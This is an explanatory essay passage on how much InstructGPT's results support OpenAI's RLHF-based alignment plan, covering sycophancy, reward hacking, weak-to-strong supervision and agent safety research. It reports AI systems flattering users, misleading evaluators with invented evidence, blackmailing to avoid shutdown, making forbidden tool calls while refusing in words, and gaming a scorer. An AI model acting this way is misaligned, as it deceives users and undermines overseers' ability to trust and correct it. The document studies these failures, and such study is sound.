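Each run's win rate is against the supervised model it started from. A reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from preferences, which suggests that the learned rewards captured little of value beyond what that reward measured.

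OpenAI's language models, not people, judged these comparisons, and they may have favored length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain their choices. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Longer answers can also be better when the extra text is informative.

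People may have preferred InstructGPT's answers for their style. This is a more serious doubt about its win over the SFT model than about its win over GPT-3, because GPT-3 often failed even to attempt the task.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to have written it.

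To test whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

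A more direct test used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. It compared how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one that did not. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

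Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false beliefs were not their own, so they had no pride to protect, but they could not look anything up. Much of their error therefore probably came from failing to recognize the truth, not from liking flattery. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

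Optimizing against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and reduced others under best-of-n sampling. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when optimization should make it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, every answer that agrees gets one score, and every answer that corrects the user gets another. In the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of agreement become

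$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

If the original model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. If agreement scores 0.02 higher than correction, labelers would choose it about 50.5% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that difference multiplies the odds by e, to about 0.68, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time. If correction scores 0.02 higher instead, agreement falls to about 8%. Actual training may stop well short of either result, but a bias too small to notice in a sample of labels can still have a large effect.

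Agreeable answers and corrections each get a range of scores. Light optimization favors whichever kind scores higher on average, but the effect of heavy optimization depends mostly on the highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average. Optimization can't amplify agreement with a false belief if the original model never agrees with it. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common and that optimization changed behavior in every setup they tried.

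### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

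The models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved their work more often. The figures for approval and for accepting wrong answers are in percentage points.

| Task and source of reward | Approval | Accepting wrong answers | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes on chatbots | +9.4 | +23.5 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | +24.1 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
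| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | +18.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Nobody had told the models to mislead people, but after RLHF the reading models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

The programming result is less surprising. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Training on that reward did little to teach the model to handle difficult cases. The first reading result is more worrying because its reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and nobody had designed it to be easy to fool.

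The evaluators had only three minutes, too little time to carefully read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Small models may also have had little room to improve at the tasks themselves. The experiment therefore does not show that RLHF usually fails to improve accuracy, but it does resemble the situation that worried OpenAI in 2022, in which people have to judge work they cannot fully check.

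Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the models' internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did no better than chance.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

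In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

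Before release, automated evaluations were positive, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment without published figures, and the company changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the episode is clear evidence against relying on user preference alone. OpenAI's 2022 plan cited customers' preference for InstructGPT as a sign of progress, and three years later users preferred a model that the company itself considered worse.

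User feedback also helped expose the problem within two days of the full release. People may like a flattering answer when they rate it and still dislike the model after using it for a while. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should catch flattery that becomes annoying, but it would do less about flattery that people continue to enjoy.

### How strong is the bias?

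A model should agree with a user who is right, so not all agreement is sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, across three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

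| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The bias was small on average, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer flattery. They also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues that found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

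A small average preference for wrong answers is only partly reassuring, because optimization can amplify it. Even if most users in the data are right, a model may learn that it is rewarded for agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

The Chatbot Arena figure is evidence of a problem with public leaderboards, which rank models by votes like these. Visitors to the site who made an invalid moral claim, for example about who was to blame in a quarrel, tended to vote for the answer that took their side. The overall gap was larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). A developer who tunes a model to climb these rankings therefore has some incentive to make it agree with people who are wrong. The two answers in a vote usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for other reasons.

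Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, showed almost no overall bias and slightly favored responses that pushed back on invalid moral claims. Its creators designed the dataset to study differences in values, which may have led annotators to judge more critically. The bias seems to depend heavily on who the annotators are and what developers ask them to do.

### How well do corrections work?

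Developers can measure these biases and train against them, which is the main reply to the evidence above. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic just by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it scored. When they used the reward model without that request to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model, about 75% of the chosen answers on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25%, so the reward model often failed to select truthful answers that were available.

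Corrections for length have also had partial success. On the WebGPT data, Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to its training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy. None of their methods worked on all three datasets.

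Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. To use this penalty, a developer has to identify prompts in which the user's belief is false. The penalty guarantees only that sycophancy does not increase, so a model that was already sycophantic could remain so.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge that scored answers for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the judge was told to downplay those qualities. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

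Some of the pressure to agree with users comes after training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Developers who want assistants to remember their users will have to correct for this effect separately.

Newer models may well be less sycophantic. Of the five assistants tested in 2023, GPT-4 was the least easily swayed by users' suggestions, and in January 2026 Leike reported large improvements in alignment generally. But studies define and measure sycophancy so differently that their results are hard to compare, and Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy persists in leading models.

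Corrections are most likely to work when someone can establish the right answer, as with a known misconception or a program with thorough tests. They are much harder to apply when the evaluators are unsure, and for those cases OpenAI's plan relied on AI-assisted evaluation.

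## Which conditions that matter to the plan did InstructGPT not test?

InstructGPT's labelers mostly compared short answers to everyday requests. OpenAI's plan needs human feedback to keep working under very different conditions:

| | InstructGPT experiments | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of work | One response to one prompt | Long research projects that a model carries out largely by itself |
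| Ease of judging | Answers that labelers could mostly judge by reading them | Large codebases and scientific papers |
| Ability of the model | Below its labelers' on most tasks | Eventually above its supervisors' |
| Kind of task | Mostly English requests, similar to the training prompts | Tasks that nobody has supervised |
| Users | Ordinary customers | Also people determined to misuse the model |
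| Aims of the model | Unknown | Good enough to rely on when nobody can check the work |

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, because they worked on existing models, they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Working on existing models did give them quick feedback on what worked.

### Tasks that people cannot easily judge

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip any evaluation that needed expertise they lacked. This was sensible quality control, but it also excluded some of the cases that matter most to the plan. In 2022, OpenAI's evidence on such cases came from three other projects.

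For one of them, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) divided novels into short passages. A fine-tuned GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. Labelers needed to read only the text the model was summarizing at each step. Asking them to read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

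The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details. A labeler working from passage summaries also can't tell when they omit a clue that becomes important in the last chapter. Books are unusually easy to divide, and Wu and colleagues left open how many real tasks can be broken up this way. A flaw in a large codebase, for example, may lie in how two parts interact, so someone who checks each part separately could miss it.

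The second project was WebGPT, a model that browsed the web and supplied quotations and links. OpenAI reported that people already preferred its answers to human-written ones on simple questions. Links make claims quicker to check, but evaluators need the least help with simple questions.

The third project provided the most direct evidence. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's critical comments helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers with the model's help also found the intended flaws 50% more often when the summaries were deliberately misleading. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault.

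Most of the texts were short enough for a labeler to read in full, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can point out flaws people could have found but missed, while the plan needs help with flaws people could not find alone. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to explain a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. Even large models may therefore leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques.

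The critique model was trained only with supervised learning, so the 50% figure supports AI-assisted evaluation but doesn't show that RLHF produces good assistants. In August 2022, OpenAI was still building a set of coding tasks chosen to be very difficult for people to judge reliably without help.

### Models stronger than their supervisors

Nobody could yet test how well people supervise a model much more capable than themselves. OpenAI researchers therefore used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their main measure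 was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the student gets 75%, with a ceiling of 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

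The student can do better than its supervisor because it may already have the ability from pretraining, and the labels only have to indicate which ability to use. This is elicitation. The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | With the best methods tried |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | About half, when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
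| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10% | 30–40%, but only with help from the correct labels |

On the language benchmarks, the best method rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. In chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, helped. Neither method worked on every task.

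The preference result matters most for OpenAI's plan because the reward model in RLHF predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its basic form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Their test was also easier than real RLHF in one respect, because they did not train a language model against the resulting reward model. A language model trained that way could have exploited the reward model's errors. The "correct" labels were ordinary human preferences, so even full recovery would have preserved the mistakes that most labelers share.

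When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. This could happen before the student had seen all the training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly found, from theory, that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor's errors. People may not be accurate and well calibrated on hard tasks.

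The comparison with human supervisors may be too optimistic for two more reasons. Models learn to predict human writing during pretraining, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. Their training text also contains many examples of people doing tasks like those in the experiment, but it may contain no examples of superhuman work. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

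Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion, mainly on chat preferences, a task similar to the one on which OpenAI had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel for five days at a total cost of about $18,000, recovered 97%.

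The 97% figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. They also worked out test answers from changes in their scores. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough.

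The agents made progress because a program could give them a score for how close they were to the ceiling. Calculating that score requires the correct answers, so it can't be done for a task that nobody can judge. The researchers hope that a general solution to weak supervision, found on tasks with known answers, would carry over to tasks without them.

### Other languages and code

Ouyang and colleagues cited InstructGPT's behavior in French and on questions about code as evidence that instruction following could extend to tasks with little supervision. They considered this important because having people supervise every task a model performs would be far too expensive.

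"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that InstructGPT answered questions about code reliably, but it gives only examples, not measured rates. A small test could have measured, for instance, how often InstructGPT replied in the language of the prompt. If the model had received 400 customer prompts translated into French and answered 240 of them in French, the rate would have been 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

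InstructGPT often replies in English to instructions in other languages, which suggests one way that generalization can go wrong. In almost all of its training data, following the instruction also meant answering in English, so training did little to favor the rule "do what the user asks" over the rule "do what the user asks, in English". OpenAI could easily notice this mistake, but it might miss a similar one on a task that people can't judge.

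The same feedback can have different effects depending on what a model learned beforehand, as Anthropic later showed in a small experiment. Researchers trained models on different written specifications of their values, then fine-tuned them all on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Afterward, the models expressed different preferences in areas such as art and transportation, each in line with its own specification.

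French and code are also easier to check than the tasks the plan is ultimately about. Many people can read French or check a short program, so developers can find failures and add training data. For tasks beyond human judgment, developers would have to trust that the model generalizes correctly, with much less opportunity to check.

### From conversation to autonomous work

InstructGPT's one-response episodes did not test long tasks, in which even rare failures add up. Suppose a model behaves as intended on 99% of its turns and its failures are independent. Over 249 turns, the median length of a software engineering attempt in the Microsoft AI training run mentioned earlier, the chance of no failure at all is

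$$0.99^{249} \approx 0.08$$

or 8%. Real failures are not independent, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it. But a win rate for single responses does not measure how often that happens.

Safety training on chats had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but Anthropic found that it was not enough when its Claude 4 models worked as agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why these models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, using tools such as email. In one scenario, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the person responsible. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's training in being helpful, honest and harmless had used standard RLHF data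 from chats, with no examples of agents using tools.

Their explanation is that, in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, so it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction story. GPT-3 made a milder version of the same error when it answered a request with a list of similar requests. The evidence is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AI systems improved its behavior.

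Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests, but the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers thought this reward model was bad at identifying proper behavior in such situations. Human feedback from ordinary chats had apparently not trained it to recognize what a good agent should do.

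Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a set of ordinary conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and used no tools. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

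Chat training can therefore sometimes improve an agent's behavior. In Anthropic's work on written specifications, after a model had trained on its specification, training on simple one-turn conversations could also improve its behavior in complex agent tasks. But both results needed more than the kind of preference ranking that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

Good results on scenarios like those used in training can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it behaved badly much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agent tests, but Kutasov and colleagues said their tests could not rule out harmful autonomous actions in other situations.

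Other developers' models also refuse requests in chat that they carry out as agents. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five models with downloadable weights on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. A program checked whether the model had tried to do something forbidden. The last two columns of the table cover only requests that the model refused in chat.

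| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | Same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of whether a model would act safely. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call afterward. Command R's low rate is limited evidence of safety because the model used tools on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The chat and tool versions were also worded differently, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

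Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a signal associated with refusing. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

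These models were fairly small, but stronger ones have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused a request in writing while making the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. They did this 219 times even when instructed to check that an action was authorized before taking it. A labeler who saw only the final reply, as InstructGPT's labelers did, would have marked these cases as safe.

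InstructGPT's main tests used ordinary customers' prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well a model resists deliberate attempts to get around its training. Even much newer models sometimes fail to resist such attempts.

### Hidden aims

A test of outputs can't reveal a model's motives if different motives lead to the same outputs. Suppose one model aims to serve the user and another aims only to win the evaluator's approval. On an easy question with a competent evaluator, both give the correct answer. Someone trying to work out which model they have could update their odds as follows:

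$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{serves the user})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{seeks approval})}$$

If both models are equally likely to give the observed answers, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such answers the evaluator sees. The evaluator therefore can't use InstructGPT's win rate to distinguish between aims that would produce the same behavior on OpenAI's test prompts but different behavior elsewhere.

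## How much support did InstructGPT give to the plan as a whole?

Leike thought InstructGPT's success was good news for the whole plan, even though the experiments tested only its easiest part. He reasoned that a failure would have counted against the plan, so a success had to count at least somewhat in its favor. Critics replied that they had always expected human feedback to work on models as weak as GPT-3.

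### Leike's case for optimism

In his December 2022 defense of the plan, which Longterm Wiki preserves, Leike gave five reasons for optimism:

- AI had developed in ways that made alignment look easier, and the experimental evidence so far was favorable.
- OpenAI only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people can.
- Evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.
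- Researchers could improve their methods step by step and measure the results.
- Language models would be smart enough to do useful alignment research.

InstructGPT is part of the experimental evidence in the first reason, but that reason also covers a change unrelated to human feedback. A few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI seemed to be training agents from scratch in games, with simple goals such as surviving or winning. Those agents would have known little about human values, whereas language models learn about them in pretraining.

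In 2023, Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that InstructGPT had worked much better than he had ever hoped. He had thought even the 2017 project on simulated robots was more likely than not to fail in the time available. He did not expect RLHF to align systems much smarter than people. But he said that if researchers had failed to align even the models of the day, they should have become more pessimistic, and that "the converse also holds".

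He found it "wild" that labelers preferred such a small model to GPT-3. He also called the result unsurprising to some extent, because a model trained on human preferences should be better at satisfying them.

### How much should a success count?

Bayes' rule shows when Leike's argument works. Call the plan "sound" if following it would produce AI systems that people can trust to do alignment research. After InstructGPT's success, the probability that the plan is sound should be

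$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{success})=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})+P(\text{success}\mid\text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})}$$

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the plan is sound, and thinks InstructGPT was 90% likely to succeed if the plan is sound and 60% likely if it isn't. InstructGPT's success then raises their confidence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The table compares this case with three others. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

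| Chance of success if the plan is sound | Chance of success if it is unsound | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 45% | 30% | 60% | 44% |

Leike was right that the converse holds, but it can be much weaker than the original claim. In the top row, failure would have lowered confidence by 30 points, while success raises it by only 10, because success was likely either way. If success was equally likely in both cases, as in the second row, it should not change anyone's mind.

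However surprising a success is, it supports the plan only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the plan were unsound. In the bottom row, success was less likely than failure whether or not the plan was sound, but it raises confidence no more than in the top row. Leike's doubts in 2017 were about getting the method to work in the time available, which has little to do with whether it would still work on models smarter than their supervisors.

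The plan also has several parts that all have to work. Suppose RLHF has a 70% chance of working on tasks people can judge. If it does, AI assistance has a 50% chance of extending it to harder tasks, and if that works too, the resulting systems have a 50% chance of doing trustworthy research. The whole plan then has a 17.5% chance of working. If InstructGPT raises the first probability to 95%, the plan's chance rises only to about 24%, and certainty that RLHF works on tasks people can judge would raise it only to 25%.

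### Why critics were not impressed

Critics of the plan thought the second row was closer to the truth. They expected the problems they feared most, such as models that deceive their developers or seek power, to appear only in much more capable systems. They would therefore also expect labelers to like InstructGPT, so the result gave them no reason to change their view. Leike made a similar concession in his essay, warning readers not to get carried away by the evidence because "we're not facing the real problems yet".

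RLHF might also look sound until it fails. As long as evaluators understand what a model is doing, they can catch its bad behavior and train it away. Failures would then become common only once the model was beyond their understanding, so experiments on weaker models would give little warning. Leike explained to 80,000 Hours that developers want a model to learn not to write bugs, but their feedback is equally consistent with the model learning to avoid only the bugs that people find.

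A defender can reply that researchers don't have to wait for superhuman models to study this. They can give a model a weak supervisor, as OpenAI did in its weak-to-strong experiments, and see whether the model exploits the supervisor's mistakes. Leike also wanted to deliberately train some models to deceive, to check whether OpenAI's tests would catch them. These experiments are better evidence about the plan's later parts than InstructGPT is, because an unsound plan would be much more likely to fail them.

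In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project led by Leike and Sutskever to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and said the work would take "scientific and technical breakthroughs". In the August 2022 plan, it had hoped to build an aligned research assistant without fundamentally new ideas. That was a more modest goal, so OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind. But it clearly did not think that scaling up RLHF was all that remained to be done after InstructGPT.

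In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz (2023) welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

The essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes the criticism furthest. It argues that the older, pessimistic theories are about powerful agents that can model the world as people do, so studies of current language models neither confirm nor refute them. This probably goes too far as an objection to OpenAI's plan, which relies on a series of intermediate systems. Each system provides some evidence about the next if the two are similar. The objection is much stronger if the way AI works changes suddenly between one system and the next, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2022.

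### Can researchers judge the assistant's work?

In a forum discussion of Leike's essay, *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, one commenter agreed that judging behavior is usually easier than producing it, but thought judging a model's motives would be much harder. A model with bad motives could also use its outputs to manipulate its evaluators, which would make its behavior harder to judge too.

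Leike agreed that motives matter. He thought it mattered whether they came from the reward model, which researchers can test extensively and partly interpret, or from some hidden process inside the language model. He was "pretty bullish" about evaluating both the reward model and the behavior. Later tests give less reason for confidence, because they found that Claude 2's reward model sometimes favored persuasive falsehoods.

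The same commenter distinguished assisting alignment research from doing it. Google Docs assists alignment research, but it isn't a plan for solving alignment. A tool that makes researchers 20% more productive would help, but OpenAI's plan depends on systems that can take over most of the work. InstructGPT showed that RLHF could make a model a better assistant, but it was far too weak to show whether a model could be a trustworthy researcher.

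Another participant asked about the philosophical problems in alignment, such as what it means to help someone whose goals are confused. Leike said he was less optimistic about getting help from AI there, because evaluating philosophy is often much harder than evaluating technical work and may not be easier than producing it. He could imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that was very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks required solving many new philosophical problems. The participant answered that even a few could be a big problem.

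InstructGPT's results on everyday requests are weak evidence about how well experts would judge a new theory of alignment.

### Have the hard parts arrived yet?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, accepted that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He reviewed the reasons people had expected alignment to be hard and asked which of them developers had faced.

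One reason was that it is hard to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether the model went wrong, they can fix the problem and check that the fix worked. Hubinger thought people could still do this with the models of late 2025. Some records were so long that AI help was useful, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human understanding.

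His other concern was that a model might behave well in every situation people can check, but for the wrong reasons. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | View in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone makes a model misaligned | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, a character the model can imitate | 10–15% | Developers had seen this, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
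| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers had barely encountered it |

Base models had become much larger without turning into agents with their own goals, so Hubinger lowered his estimate for pretraining. He gave no new figures for the other two. Good results should reduce a worry only when they would have been less likely if the worry were justified.

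By that standard, InstructGPT provides no evidence about long tasks, because its training episodes ended after one response. It provides slight evidence about personas, because a small amount of reinforcement learning did not produce an obviously hostile character. But Hubinger's concern was that more capable models would adopt personas better at hiding their misalignment.

Hubinger still thought that using AI to automate alignment research was "a very good plan". He argued that people should also work on the hard problems themselves, because aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of them first. Researchers who have not studied a problem will also find it hard to judge an AI's work on it. And if companies are racing each other, there may be too little time to leave everything to the AI at the end.

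### The case for updating more

One reader replied to Hubinger that smooth progress should make people trust the theory behind the older pessimistic predictions less. The reader argued that AI had not passed through the human range of intelligence in minutes, and that capable models did not always behave like ruthless optimizers. The reader also expected each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor, so developers could learn from their failures along the way.

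*Alignment will happen by default* makes a similar argument from the behavior of current models. It asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have so far, even though the idea appears in their training data.

InstructGPT's results are good evidence against the prediction that alignment would fail early. They are much weaker evidence against critics who expected RLHF to work for years and then fail, because those critics also predicted good results in the meantime. Smooth progress does support one of the plan's assumptions, that the change from current models to AGI will be fairly continuous.

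Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could do harm without being powerful enough to take over. If developers used it to build its successor, it could sabotage their safety research or align the successor with itself. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

Their disagreement depends partly on how often developers would notice a failure. Suppose each new model has a 95% chance of being aligned if its predecessor was. The chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is then

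$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If developers catch and fix four out of five failures before using the model to build the next one, the chance of success at each step rises to 99%, and the chance over ten generations rises to about 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why detecting failures matters to a plan that proceeds in small steps.

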